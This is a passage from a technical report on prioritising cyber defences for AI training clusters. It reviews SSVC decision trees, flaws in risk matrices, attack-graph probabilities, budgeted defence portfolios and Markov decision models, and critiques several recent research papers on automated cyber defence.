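CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes a method that Carnegie Mellon University created with the agency in 2019. SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree, a set of questions whose answers lead to an action. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that requires US federal agencies to set patching deadlines by four criteria, and the SSVC tree for it has only four questions:

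- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding the target to exploiting the flaw?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the vulnerable software, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to all but the second for every CVE identifier, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). The organisation has to work out for itself which of its machines are exposed. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives a deadline for each of the 16 combinations:

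| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a search for intruders |
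| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and a search for intruders | 3 days | 3 days and a search for intruders |

The tree is quick to use and easy to audit, but none of its questions cover the machine's value. Suppose a new flaw gives total control of every BMC in a training cluster, the BMCs are on a private network, and nobody has reported an attack. If attackers can automate the exploit, the operator has 60 days to fix the flaw, which is two-thirds of a 90-day run. Otherwise, the operator may wait for the next major upgrade, which could come after the run. A forgotten test server with the same flaw would get the same deadline.

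CISA's earlier tree (CISA, 2022) took account of the organisation's mission. It recommended repairing an automatable flaw with no known exploit sooner than usual if the affected system was essential, and on the normal schedule if it wasn't. A training operator can partly restore this distinction by treating its most critical systems as if they were publicly exposed. The deadline for the BMC flaw would then fall from 60 days to three days, or from the next upgrade to 14 days if attackers can't automate the exploit.

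The directive doesn't bind private AI developers, although CISA offers its approach as a practical tool for any organisation. It may still affect developers that rent from a cloud provider, because FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, has aligned its own rules with the directive. Those rules become mandatory for certified services on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. It also lets a provider block the route to a flaw instead of repairing it fully. For a cluster in the middle of a run, cutting off access to the BMCs for a few weeks may be far less disruptive than restarting 12,500 servers.

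### What a risk matrix hides

Many organisations combine likelihood and impact in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of impact along the other and a rating in each cell. CISA's 2022 guide uses a similar three-by-three grid to combine two kinds of impact, harm to an organisation's mission and harm to public well-being. Five of the nine cells are rated high and only one is rated low, so the grid can't distinguish between cases rated high.

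Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known criticism of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Both errors appear in a matrix with these bands:

- likelihood is low below 10 per cent, medium up to 50 per cent, and high above that
- impact is low below $10 million, medium up to $100 million, and high above that

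In the matrix, low combined with high gives a medium rating, and medium combined with high gives a high one. The hypothetical operator from the start of the report faces a 1 per cent annual chance of a $2 billion theft and a 60 per cent chance of a $5 million outage. The matrix rates both medium, although their expected losses are $20 million and $3 million. If the operator also faces a 12 per cent chance of a transformer failure costing $110 million, the matrix rates that risk high, although its expected loss of $13.2 million is less than that of the theft.

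Cox also found that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Training clusters fit this pattern because servers fail every day, while a theft of weights may not happen even once in a decade.

One way to repair the matrix is to use logarithmic scales, as E. S. Levine proposed in *Improving risk matrices* (2012). Each band covers the same multiple, such as a factor of ten, so adding the two band numbers roughly corresponds to multiplying likelihood by impact. In this example, the likelihood bands run from 1 (0.1 to 1 per cent) to 3 (10 to 100 per cent), and the impact bands run from 1 ($1 million to $10 million) to 4 ($1 billion to $10 billion). The theft scores 2 + 4 = 6, the transformer 3 + 3 = 6 and the outage 3 + 1 = 4. The outage now correctly ranks below the other two, and the theft no longer ranks below the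 transformer. However, two risks with the same total can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss.

Other defenders say that managers use a matrix to start a discussion rather than to divide up a budget, and that nobody has exact probabilities anyway. That defence is fair where experts can describe the risks only in words, and Cox asked for caution and a clear explanation of the judgements behind each rating rather than a ban. But an operator that already has figures like the ones above loses information by sorting them into bands.

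### From single flaws to paths

CVSS and EPSS both score one flaw at a time, but intruders often combine several. CISA gives the example of two flaws in the same product. The more severe flaw, which has the higher score, lets an attacker run commands but requires access to the network. The milder one leaks information to anyone on the internet, which the attacker can use to get that access. Fixing only the more severe flaw would close this route, but an organisation would be mistaken to dismiss that flaw as unreachable.

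An attack graph maps such combinations. Its nodes are positions an intruder can reach, such as control of a server, and its arrows are the steps between them. If a path has *k* steps, and each succeeds with a probability that already assumes success at the step before, the chance of completing the path is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

If several independent paths lead to the same target, the chance that at least one succeeds is

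1 − (1 − *P*₁) × (1 − *P*₂) × …

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the step probabilities. Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, a preprint from Aalto University and the defence company Lockheed Martin, calculate them from vulnerability scores. They divide each flaw's exploitability score by the highest possible score, which gives a number *e* between 0 and 1, and treat that number as a probability. If a program has several flaws, the chance that an attacker can break into it is

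*p* = 1 − (1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × …

Three flaws with values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. The formula assumes that the flaws are independent and that exploiting any of them puts the attacker in the same position. It also gives a probability close to 1 when the list of flaws is long. One workstation in the study has 170 known flaws, and if all were in one program and each had a value of just 0.05, the formula would give a chance of a break-in above 99.9 per cent. An exploitability score describes how easy a flaw is to use, not how often attackers succeed with it, so these results are better for comparing machines than for estimating losses.

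### The Ukrainian grid test

Herttuainen and colleagues tested two methods on the cyberattack of 23 December 2015 that cut power to up to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for about three hours. The attackers sent phishing emails, collected passwords, moved into the control network and opened circuit breakers from the operators' screens. They then tried to wipe the computers in the control centre.

Aalto's method uses an attack graph, while Lockheed Martin's uses reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error which sequences of attacks earn the highest reward. The researchers applied both methods to the same 11 devices. The power company's real network plan isn't public, so they built a simplified one from incident reports and their own assumptions, and added newer equipment for comparison. They also assumed that the network never blocks a connection shown in the graph.

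To rank the devices, they removed the flaws from one device at a time and recalculated the expected impact at the end of the attack. The device whose repair reduced it most was a control interface called simatic_hci_1, followed by a second control interface and a programmable controller. The ranking differs sharply from what a list of flaws would suggest:

| Device | Known flaws | Expected impact at the device | Effect of securing it on the end of the attack |
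|---|---|---|---|
| Database server | 34 | 47.2 | None |
| Control interface simatic_hci_1 | 48 | 20.8 | Largest reduction |
| Engineering workstation | 170 | 9.5 | None |

The impact figures use average CVSS values and have no unit. The database server has the highest figure because it is near the point of entry and many attack steps pass through it. But neither it nor the workstation is on a path to the attackers' final target, so securing them wouldn't have protected the power supply. In a training cluster, this kind of test could show that every route to the checkpoints passes through a well-maintained login server and none through a server with many old flaws. But if the database itself holds secrets, the operator has to run the test again with the database as the target.

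Herttuainen and colleagues report that both methods found the attack routes in the incident record, but this is weaker evidence than the mutual cross-validation they take it to be. Both methods used the same assumed network, and the researchers allowed the learning agents only techniques associated with Sandworm, the group that open sources blame for the attack. The agents' preferred sequence also relies on a flaw with a 2016 identifier, which nobody could have looked up at the time of the attack in December 2015.

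That sequence has three steps, each with a 0.77 chance of success, so the calculated chance that all three succeed is 0.77³, or 0.46. All three steps exploit the same flaw in the same program on the same device. If an attacker who gets the exploit working once can usually repeat it, the true chance is closer to 0.77.

The researchers also ran the attack graph with Lockheed Martin's own threat score, IronMiner, instead of CVSS exploitability. The most important device stayed the same, but the expected impact of a network switch at the edge of the graph rose from 0.9 to 7.3. The choice of score therefore affects results most in the parts of the network that seem least urgent.

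Testing the removal of one device at a time can also miss a danger. Suppose two unguarded routes lead to the weights, and an attacker is certain to succeed on either. Closing one leaves the risk at 100 per cent, so each repair scores zero when tested alone, even though closing both would eliminate the risk. An operator should therefore also test pairs of repairs, especially where it has built in backup connections.

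### A budget for three defences

The Aalto and Lockheed Martin team leaves cost to future work. An operator has to include it, and the standard way to state the problem is the 0-1 knapsack, named after a hiker who can't carry everything. For each defence *i*, let *xᵢ* be 1 if the operator buys it and 0 if not. If defence *i* costs *cᵢ* and reduces the risk by *gᵢ*, and the budget is *B*, the operator looks for the choice that maximises

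*g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + … + *gₙxₙ*

while keeping

*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *cₙxₙ* ≤ *B*

The set of defences an operator chooses is its mitigation portfolio. If each defence's gain is a fixed number, a computer can quickly find the best portfolio within a budget, even with hundreds of defences to choose from. In a training cluster, however, the gain from a defence usually depends on what else the operator has bought.

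A hypothetical cluster has two independent routes to its checkpoint store. An attacker has a 0.20 chance of getting in through a staff login and a 0.08 chance of getting in through the management network. On either route, the attacker then has a 0.50 chance of copying the checkpoint. The chance of complete success is therefore 0.10 through the staff login and 0.04 through the management network, so the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.96, or 0.136.

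The operator has a budget of 10 and three defences to choose from:

- **A**, stronger staff logins, costs 4 and cuts the chance of success at the login step by 80 per cent.
- **B**, isolating the management network, costs 5 and cuts the chance at that step by 90 per cent.
- **C**, a second person's approval for every bulk copy, costs 6 and cuts the chance at the last step by 70 per cent on both routes.

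With three defences there are only eight possible portfolios, so the operator can calculate them all:

| Portfolio | Cost | Remaining risk | Within the budget of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.136 | Yes |
| A | 4 | 0.059 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 0.104 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 0.042 | Yes |
| A and B | 9 | 0.024 | Yes |
| A and C | 10 | 0.018 | Yes |
| B and C | 11 | 0.031 | No |
| A, B and C | 15 | 0.007 | No |

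The best affordable choice is A and C. With both in place, the login route has a 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.006 chance of success and the management route has a 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.012 chance, for a total risk of 0.018.

Together, A and C reduce the risk by 0.118, which is less than the sum of their separate reductions. Both protect the login route, and a thief stopped by A never reaches the step that C protects. Alone, A reduces the risk by 0.077 and C by 0.094. Adding these gives 0.171, which is more than the whole risk of 0.136 and would imply a negative chance of theft.

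In this case, an operator that added the separate gains would still have picked the right pair, but a small change could mislead it. Suppose the budget is 9 and a supplier offers defence D, which monitors staff logins, costs 4 and cuts the attacker's chance of success at the login step by 75 per cent. Alone, D reduces the risk by 0.072, compared with 0.032 for B. C still has the largest separate gain, but buying it would leave too little money for a second defence. The operator would therefore buy A and D, whose separate gains add up to 0.149, compared with 0.109 for A and B. However, A and D together leave a risk of 0.045, compared with 0.024 for A and B, because A already makes the login route difficult and D does not protect the management network.

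A common shortcut is to buy the defence with the largest gain per unit of cost, recalculate the other gains, and repeat. With D on offer and a budget of 9, this finds A and B. With a budget of 10, it misses the better pair, A and C, because after A is bought, B reduces the risk by 0.0071 per unit of cost and C by only 0.0069. Checking every portfolio avoids this error but soon becomes impossible as the list of defences grows. Twenty defences allow about a million portfolios, and the 288 controls in NIST's draft overlay would allow about 5 × 10⁸⁶. An operator can shorten the list to 15 or 20 serious candidates, or use methods that learn good portfolios by simulation.

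Errors in the estimates can matter more than the choice of algorithm. If the attacker's chance of getting in through the management network is 0.15 instead of 0.08, A and B become a slightly better pair than A and C, and they cost less. On RAND's five-point scale, 0.08 and 0.15 both score 1.

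## Planning defences with Markov decision models

Markov decision models treat defence as a sequence of choices in which each decision affects the next. A knapsack calculation, by contrast, gives one mitigation portfolio and assumes that nothing changes afterwards. During a 90-day training run, vendors announce flaws, alerts arrive, and the amount of work that could be lost grows every day. An operator that spent its budget well on day 1 still has to decide on day 45 whether to interrupt the run for a firmware update.

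### Choosing again each day

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. It has five parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example from a training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| States, *S* | The situations the cluster can be in | 45 days of training remain, the management controllers (BMCs) have a known flaw, and no intruder has used it |
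| Actions, *A* | What the operator can do at each step | Update the firmware today, or wait another day |
| Transitions, *P* | The chance of moving to each possible next state, given the present state and the action | If the operator waits, an intruder has a 0.2 per cent chance of getting in before tomorrow |
| Rewards, *R* | The gain or cost of each action in each state | Updating costs two days of training |
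| Discount factor, *γ* | A number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards | If *γ* is 1, a day lost next month counts as much as a day lost today |

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Under the best policy, the value *V* of a state *s* satisfies the Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × Σ *P*(*s*′ given *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)]

The sum covers every possible next state *s*′. Under this equation, the operator's best action is the one with the highest combined immediate reward and expected later value. For a run with a fixed end date, the operator can solve the equation by starting at the last day and working backwards.

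Take the firmware flaw in the table. Suppose an intruder who used it would cost the operator 30 days of work, and the update is free once the run has ended. Let *C*(*n*) be the lowest expected loss, in days, when *n* days remain and the flaw is still open. Then *C*(0) = 0, and

*C*(*n*) = the smaller of 2 and 0.002 × 30 + 0.998 × *C*(*n* − 1)

The 2 is the number of days lost by updating now, and the longer expression is the number lost by waiting one more day. Waiting loses 0.06 days when one day of the run remains, 1.97 when 34 remain, and 2.03 when 35 remain. The operator should therefore update at once if at least 35 days remain, and otherwise wait until the run ends. A method that gives the update a single score can't produce an answer that depends on the date.

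The calculation assumes that the daily risk stays the same. If attackers need a few weeks to turn the announcement into a working exploit, the risk rises over time, and the state has to include the number of days since the announcement. Each fact the operator adds multiplies the number of states.

Operators rarely know the transition probabilities. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, avoids the problem by having a program try actions many times in a simulator. The program keeps a score *Q* for each pair of state and action, and adjusts the score after every trial:

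new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best *Q* in the next state)

The learning rate *α* sets how much one trial can change the score. *Markov Decision Process For Automatic Cyber Defense* (Zhou, Enoch and Kim, 2022) applied this method to a simulated network of eight hosts, each with one known flaw. The defender could apply any of three patches or block any of three connections, and the program trained for 5,000 rounds. When the attacker could take any route, the program blocked the router's connections to the only two hosts that an outsider could reach directly.

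That answer is right within the model, but an administrator could have found it from the network plan. In a training cluster, those two hosts might be the login servers that every engineer needs. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that the defender can always see which hosts the attacker has compromised, which is seldom true in a real intrusion.

### Acting on a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations, such as alerts, and the probability *Z* of each observation in each state. Since the operator can't see the state, it acts on a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the operator updates the belief:

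*b*′(*s*′) = *Z*(*o* given *s*′, *a*) × Σ *P*(*s*′ given *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*) ÷ *K*

The sum over all previous states *s* predicts how the situation has changed since the last observation. *Z* then corrects this prediction using the new observation. *K* is the numerator summed over all possible *s*′, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The simplest case has two states, an intruder in the cluster or no intruder. Suppose the operator's prior belief in an intruder is 0.05. Its detector raises an alert on a given day with probability 0.6 if there is an intruder and 0.1 if there isn't. If nobody enters or leaves between observations, the belief after one alert is

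0.05 × 0.6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.030 ÷ 0.125 = 0.24

The alert raises the estimated probability of an intruder almost fivefold, but a false alarm is still more likely. A second, independent alert would raise that probability to 0.65, and a day without one would lower it to 0.12.

Whether 0.24 justifies stopping the run depends on how much work is at risk. Suppose a pause costs one day and always prevents the loss from tampering, while tampering that goes unnoticed costs all *t* days of work done so far. Carrying on then has an expected cost of *b* × *t* days, so the operator should pause when

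*b* > 1/*t*

The threshold for pausing falls from 0.50 on day 2 to about 0.017 on day 60. An alert that doesn't justify a pause on day 2 therefore does by day 60, and in this case the pause becomes justified on day 5.

Taken literally, however, this rule soon stops the run altogether. From day 21 the threshold is below the prior of 0.05, so the rule would justify a pause every day, even without an alert. Trusted checkpoints solve most of this problem. An operator who trusts a checkpoint from day *s* can lose only *t* − *s* days, so the threshold becomes 1/(*t* − *s*). With a trusted checkpoint from day 50, the threshold on day 60 is 0.10. This is above the prior of 0.05 but below the probability of 0.24 after an alert, so only an alert justifies a pause.

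The rule also considers only today's losses. If engineers search the cluster thoroughly during a pause and find nothing, the belief falls, and the operator has less reason to pause tomorrow. A full POMDP includes this later benefit and can compare a pause with a quicker way to check for an intruder. Suppose an inspection loses a tenth of a day and always shows whether there is an intruder. With a belief of 0.24 on day 10 and no trusted checkpoint, carrying on loses an expected 2.4 days and pausing loses one. Inspecting first loses an expected 0.1 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.34 days, because the operator pauses only if the inspection finds an intruder. Inspecting is the best choice even on day 2, when carrying on would lose an expected 0.48 days. Real inspections miss some intruders, which reduces this advantage.

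### Eleven hosts and 10³⁹ states

*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) applies a POMDP to CAGE-2, a public benchmark in which a program defends a simulated network of 11 hosts. An attacker starts among the office computers and tries to disrupt a server in the operational part of the network. At each step, the defender can analyse a host, set up a decoy service, remove malware, restore a host to a safe state or do nothing. It receives only the alerts of an intrusion detection system and the results of its own analyses.

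The defender's score starts at zero and can only fall. The defender loses 1 point for restoring a host, 0.1 or 1 point per step for each compromised host, depending on its location, and a further 10 points for each step in which the main server is out of action. The benchmark has two main attackers with fixed strategies. B-LINE starts with knowledge of the network and heads straight for the server, while MEANDER explores and tries to take over every host it finds.

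Le and Stadler describe each host by how far the attacker has got, which services the host runs and which of those services the attacker has scanned. With 11 hosts, there are about 10³⁹ possible states. The computation needed for an exact belief update grows with the square of the number of states, so no computer could perform one.

They use a particle filter instead, which represents the belief by a limited number of particles, each a guess about the state of the whole network. The program copies a particle, simulates one step from it, and keeps the result only if the simulation produces the observation the defender has just received. It repeats this until it has enough particles. If 240 out of 1,000 particles have an intruder on a certain host, the estimated probability that an intruder is there is 0.24.

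However, a belief over 10³⁹ states is also too large to feed into the neural network that chooses the action. Le and Stadler therefore pick one particle at random and give the network that single guess. In the pause example, the guess would include an intruder on about 24 days out of 100. The network would never receive the probability of 0.24, which the operator has to compare with the threshold. This shortcut probably does little harm in CAGE-2, where the penalty for restoring a healthy host is 1 point, but a needless pause in training wastes a full day.

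Le and Stadler compared their method with CARDIFF, the highest-ranked entry on the CAGE-2 leaderboard. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Attacker and number of steps | CARDIFF | Le and Stadler |
|---|---|---|
| B-LINE, 30 | −3.41 | −3.42 |
| B-LINE, 100 | −13.76 | −12.82 |
| MEANDER, 30 | −5.64 | −4.22 |
| MEANDER, 100 | −16.60 | −11.56 |

Each figure is an average over 100 simulated attacks. The advantage against MEANDER is far too large to be due to chance. Against B-LINE, the methods tie over 30 steps, and the gap over 100 steps is small compared with the variation between attacks. MEANDER wanders through the network, which leaves the defender more to work out. This may be why a better estimate of the hidden state helps more against it.

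The particle filter needs a simulator that can predict the attacker's next step, and Le and Stadler had exact models of the attackers the defender would face. Neither attacker changes its strategy in response to the defender, a limitation that researchers try to remove with game models.

### Fewer states, and what they leave out

The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the network. The eight-host network of Zhou and colleagues had 1,492 states. If each of the 12,500 servers in the invented training cluster is either clean or compromised, there are 2¹²⁵⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 3,700 digits. A particle filter doesn't solve this problem, because in a large cluster few simulated steps will match the real observations exactly. If one step in a million matches, the program has to simulate a million steps, on average, for every particle it keeps.

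Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, proposes keeping a separate belief for each zone of a network instead of one belief covering every combination of zone states. The operator would track four probabilities for the four zones of a training cluster. Ghanem also suggests arranging actions in a hierarchy, so that the program might choose a zone first and then an action to take there.

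Keeping a separate belief about each zone can badly underestimate the chance of an attack that affects several zones at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder controls each of the four zones. If the zones are independent, the chance that the intruder controls all four is one in 10,000. If the same administrator's password opens all of them, the chance is one in ten. An operator that uses separate beliefs should therefore add shared passwords, firmware and suppliers to the model as items of their own.

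Most servers in a training cluster are identical, unlike those in a mixed office network, so the operator can model how many servers an intruder controls rather than which ones. For 12,500 servers, this reduces the number of states from 2¹²⁵⁰⁰ to 12,501. However, the simplified model can't represent a server that matters more than the rest, such as one that holds signing keys.

Ghanem tested a POMDP policy on a simulated factory with 74 devices, including 12 industrial controllers. In the scenario, an attacker uses AI to write a convincing message about maintenance, steals an engineer's password and tries to reprogram a controller. Over 1,000 simulated attacks, Ghanem compared the policy with two fixed sets of controls and with simple rules that tighten security whenever a signal crosses a threshold:

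| Strategy | Attacks that affected production | Mean time to detection | False alarms per day | Burden index (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed controls | 24.7% | 196 minutes | 9 | 22 |
| Stronger fixed controls | 13.1% | 134 minutes | 13 | 31 |
| Threshold rules | 7.1% | 86 minutes | 22 | 44 |
| POMDP policy | 3.3% | 51 minutes | 11 | 36 |

The burden index combines analysts' workload, storage, computing and added delay. The comparison with the threshold rules is the most useful, because both the policy and the rules adapt during an attack. The policy combines weak signals, such as an odd login time followed by engineering software on an unexpected machine, before it escalates. It let through fewer than half as many attacks as the rules and caused half as many false alarms.

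Ghanem designed the factory, attack and policy behind these figures together, and the figures assume reliable data from the gateways and workstations. A training cluster's power and cooling controls resemble such a factory more than its accelerators do. An operator would also have to add lost training time to the burden index, or the policy might treat pauses as harmless.

### Does a learned portfolio count as sequential planning?

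*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) combines a Markov decision process (MDP) with an explicit budget. The system is meant to turn an organisation's security assessment into a short list of tasks for staff to check and carry out over, say, the next month.

The assessment covers 42 practices from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, each rated from tier 1 to tier 4. A language model scored how strongly each practice supports each of 95 defences in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. For example, managing identities and credentials well makes it easier to restrict administrators' accounts. A formula then combined the ratings into a maturity score between 0 and 1 for each defence. Because real assessments are confidential, Huff and colleagues trained the system on invented organisations, 40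 per cent of them in the lowest maturity class and 10 per cent in the highest.

The attackers come from about 1,900 public threat reports, from which a language model and human analysts built profiles of roughly 180 groups. A separate statistical model learned from records of past attacks which technique tends to follow which. It predicts the next step from the longest stretch of the attacker's recent history for which it has enough data:

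chance of a technique = (times it came next + *α*) ÷ (times the history occurred + *α* × number of techniques)

The constant *α* is a smoothing term that gives some probability to steps nobody has recorded. In the worked example by Huff and colleagues, one technique came next in four of five recorded cases. With *α* set to 1 and 200 possible techniques, that technique's estimated probability is 5 ÷ 205, or 2.4 per cent. The 198 techniques that never came next have a combined probability of almost 97 per cent. If the simulator uses similar settings where data are scarce, its attackers behave more like random ones than like the groups in the reports.

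The defender has a budget of 100 units, and the same work costs an inexperienced organisation more:

cost = 100 × base share × maturity multiplier

The multiplier falls from 5.0 at the lowest maturity level to 2.0 at the highest. A cheap, simple defence with a base share of 8 per cent costs 40 units at the lowest level and 16 at the highest, so the least mature organisations can afford two such defences and the most mature can afford six. Each attacker also has a budget, which depends on its staff and number of targets.

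In each simulated episode, ten attackers try one technique after another. The defender loses as soon as one of them does serious damage, and wins if all ten run out of resources first. At every step, the program receives

reward = 100 × attackers blocked + coverage score ÷ (defences chosen + 1) + 1,000 if the defender wins

The coverage score is higher when the chosen defences work against the techniques the attackers use. Dividing it by the number of defences discourages the program from buying many that do little. But with ten attackers, blocking all of them for a single step earns 1,000 points, as much as winning. A program trained on this reward could score well by delaying attackers in episodes it eventually loses.

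A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates *Q* scores, scores each defence. The program then buys defences in order of score until the budget runs out. Because the scores don't depend on what else is in the portfolio, the program can buy two defences that protect the same route, like the two tools for staff logins in the earlier example.

Huff and colleagues next simulate the most promising attack paths against the chosen portfolio, keeping only the highest-scoring ones at each step (a beam search). They collect the specific measures that would interrupt these paths, give each a fixed value and solve a 0-1 knapsack problem to choose the final list. The fixed values again ignore overlaps between measures. This stage lets staff trace each recommendation to the attack it should stop.

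For comparison, Huff and colleagues built a conventional optimiser that chooses a portfolio without learning. They call it an oracle, although it doesn't find the best possible defence. In 1,000 episodes, the learned policy won 37.5 per cent of the time and the oracle 33.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

They then changed one training setting at a time and tested each version on 7,000 episodes. These are the versions that kept the original budgets:

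| Version | Episodes the defender won | Share of budget spent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, original settings | 2.6% | 75.5% |
| Learned policy, smaller training batches | 1.8% | 73.6% |
| Oracle | 1.8% | 79.1% |
| Learned policy, simpler reward | 1.1% | 64.1% |
| Learned policy, 100 training organisations | 0.7% | 71.8% |
| Learned policy, larger training batches | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Learned policy, 50 training organisations | 0.6% | 51.1% |

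The learned policy with its original settings still beats the oracle, and the difference is unlikely to be luck over 7,000 episodes. But both now lose more than 97 per cent of the time. Huff and colleagues say that attackers persist longer in this test, but don't explain why the win rate fell from 37.5 to 2.6 per cent when the stated budgets stayed the same. Four of the six learned versions also did worse than the oracle, which contradicts their statement that the learned policy consistently outperforms it. An operator that trained such a system with slightly different settings might get a worse plan than it would from an ordinary optimiser.

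Huff and colleagues credit the advantage to sequential decision-making, but only the attackers in their model act in sequence. The defender chooses a portfolio at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, as the oracle does. What the defender sees also stays the same throughout the episode, so it couldn't respond to an alert even if the rules allowed it to. The system therefore solves a portfolio problem, using a simulator in place of fixed estimates. It might help an operator decide what to install before a run, but it can't help them decide whether to pause on day 60. Huff and colleagues leave defences that change over time to future work.

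The paper presents a case study of two US school districts as real-world validation. The system recommended network segmentation, monitoring of program behaviour, user training and restrictions on system settings for both districts, and added rules on account use for one. These suggestions are sensible, but the study reports no outcomes, such as fewer intrusions, and doesn't compare the recommendations with an expert's plan. It therefore shows that the system can process a real assessment, but doesn't establish whether its advice works.

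### Searching for the worst attack

Defenders can also use sequential methods to plan from the attacker's side. In *AI-based Identification of Most Critical Cyberattacks in Industrial Systems*, Leao, Vempati and colleagues (2023) looked for the sequence of actions that would do the most damage to an industrial process. Their program gives the attacker a budget, sets how much of it each action uses, and simulates the process to measure the damage. An operator could use the same approach to find which of its cooling controllers most needs protection.

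The model divided attacks into gaining access, exploiting a device and disturbing the process. Experts scored the attacker's actions from 0 to 20 over three rounds of anonymous estimates. For exploiting an application exposed to the internet, their first estimates ranged from 12 to 15, and they settled on 14. The program then used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many random continuations of an attack and spends more time on the opening moves that have led to the most damage.

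Leao and colleagues tested this on a simulated electricity distribution network with 246 connection points, including solar inverters, batteries and adjustable loads. In five of nine searches, the attack began at the same one of the network's 91 load controllers, which looked no different from the others in its design or connections. The researchers could see why it mattered only by simulating the power network, and would not have identified it from a list of flaws or a network map.

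It is less clear that the tree search was needed. For comparison, Leao and colleagues generated 504,217 random attacks within the same budget. The nine searches found attacks more damaging than 93.1 per cent to over 99.9 per cent of the random ones, with most between 95 and 98.5 per cent. But an attack at the 98.4th percentile is still less damaging than about 8,000 of the random attacks.

The search compares even less favourably once computing time is considered. The random attacks took 504 hours on 32 processor cores, or about 31 attacks per core per hour. One search took 27 hours on a single processor and found an attack at the 98.4th percentile. In the same time, one core could have generated about 840 random attacks, at least one of which would almost certainly have been more damaging. This calculation is rough because the machines weren't identical. Still, an operator with a good simulator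 of its cooling could start with random attacks and try a more sophisticated search only if those prove inadequate.

The search also assumes that the defender does nothing during the attack, and that an action's price stays the same regardless of the attacker's earlier actions. Leao and colleagues leave prices that vary with those actions for future work.

### From the simulator to a real cluster

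None of these studies was run on an AI training cluster, and none of the planning methods was used to defend a live network. A policy learned in a simulator depends on how the simulator models attackers, alerts and costs, so an error in any of these can carry over into the real system.

In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) show how easily the alerts can go wrong. They emulated an office network by running real software on virtual machines, which is more realistic than a simulation. Programs imitated staff browsing the web and using a file server, while two compromised machines stole data. They then trained a neural network to recognise the stages of the attack from the traffic. In tests on the kind of traffic it had trained on, the network caught nearly all of the data theft and the movement between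 machines.

In one of Hürten and colleagues' datasets, the browsers tried and failed to send usage data to an outside service, and the resulting address lookups made up about 216,000 of 238,000 connections. No attacker caused these lookups, but they changed the mix of traffic, and the researchers report that such changes can cause a "catastrophic collapse" in a detector's performance. They tested only a detector, not a program that plans defences, but every belief in a POMDP depends on detectors like this one.

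Traffic in a training cluster changes whenever the servers write a checkpoint or start a different job. In the pause example, suppose such a change triples the detector's false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and the operator doesn't notice. After an alert, the probability of an intrusion is now only 0.095, but the operator still calculates 0.24. With ten days of work at risk, it pauses when it should carry on. If the detector instead stops detecting intruders, the operator still treats a day without alerts as evidence that there is no intruder, although it no longer is.

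Ghanem offers three precautions. The program trains only in a simulator or a test copy, never on the live system. A separate safety check examines every action the program proposes and replaces any forbidden one with a harmless default, such as keeping the current settings. In a training cluster, the check could forbid switching off the cooling or deleting the last trusted checkpoint. Finally, the program starts by only suggesting actions, and staff record which ones they accept. Later it may carry out low-risk actions itself, such as recording more logs for an hour, but people still approve anything disruptive.

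The advisory period also lets the operator check the numbers behind the belief. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1 a day, a 90-day run without intruders should produce about nine false alarms. Real intrusions are too rare for the operator to measure how often the detector catches them, so the operator has to stage some. If the detector catches 30 of 50 staged intrusions, the true detection rate is probably between 0.46 and 0.74, which puts the belief after an alert between 0.19 and 0.28. That range is narrow enough for most decisions about pausing. The prior is harder to estimate, because no test can measure how often real attackers get in. If the prior is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the same alert gives a belief of 0.06, and the operator with ten days of work at risk should let the run continue.

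## Attackers who respond to the defence

Most of the planning methods described so far assume that attackers behave the same way whatever the operator does. Both attackers in the CAGE-2 benchmark, for example, follow a fixed script. A real attacker who finds one route blocked looks for another, so an operator that strengthens the most popular route may only divert attackers to the next one.

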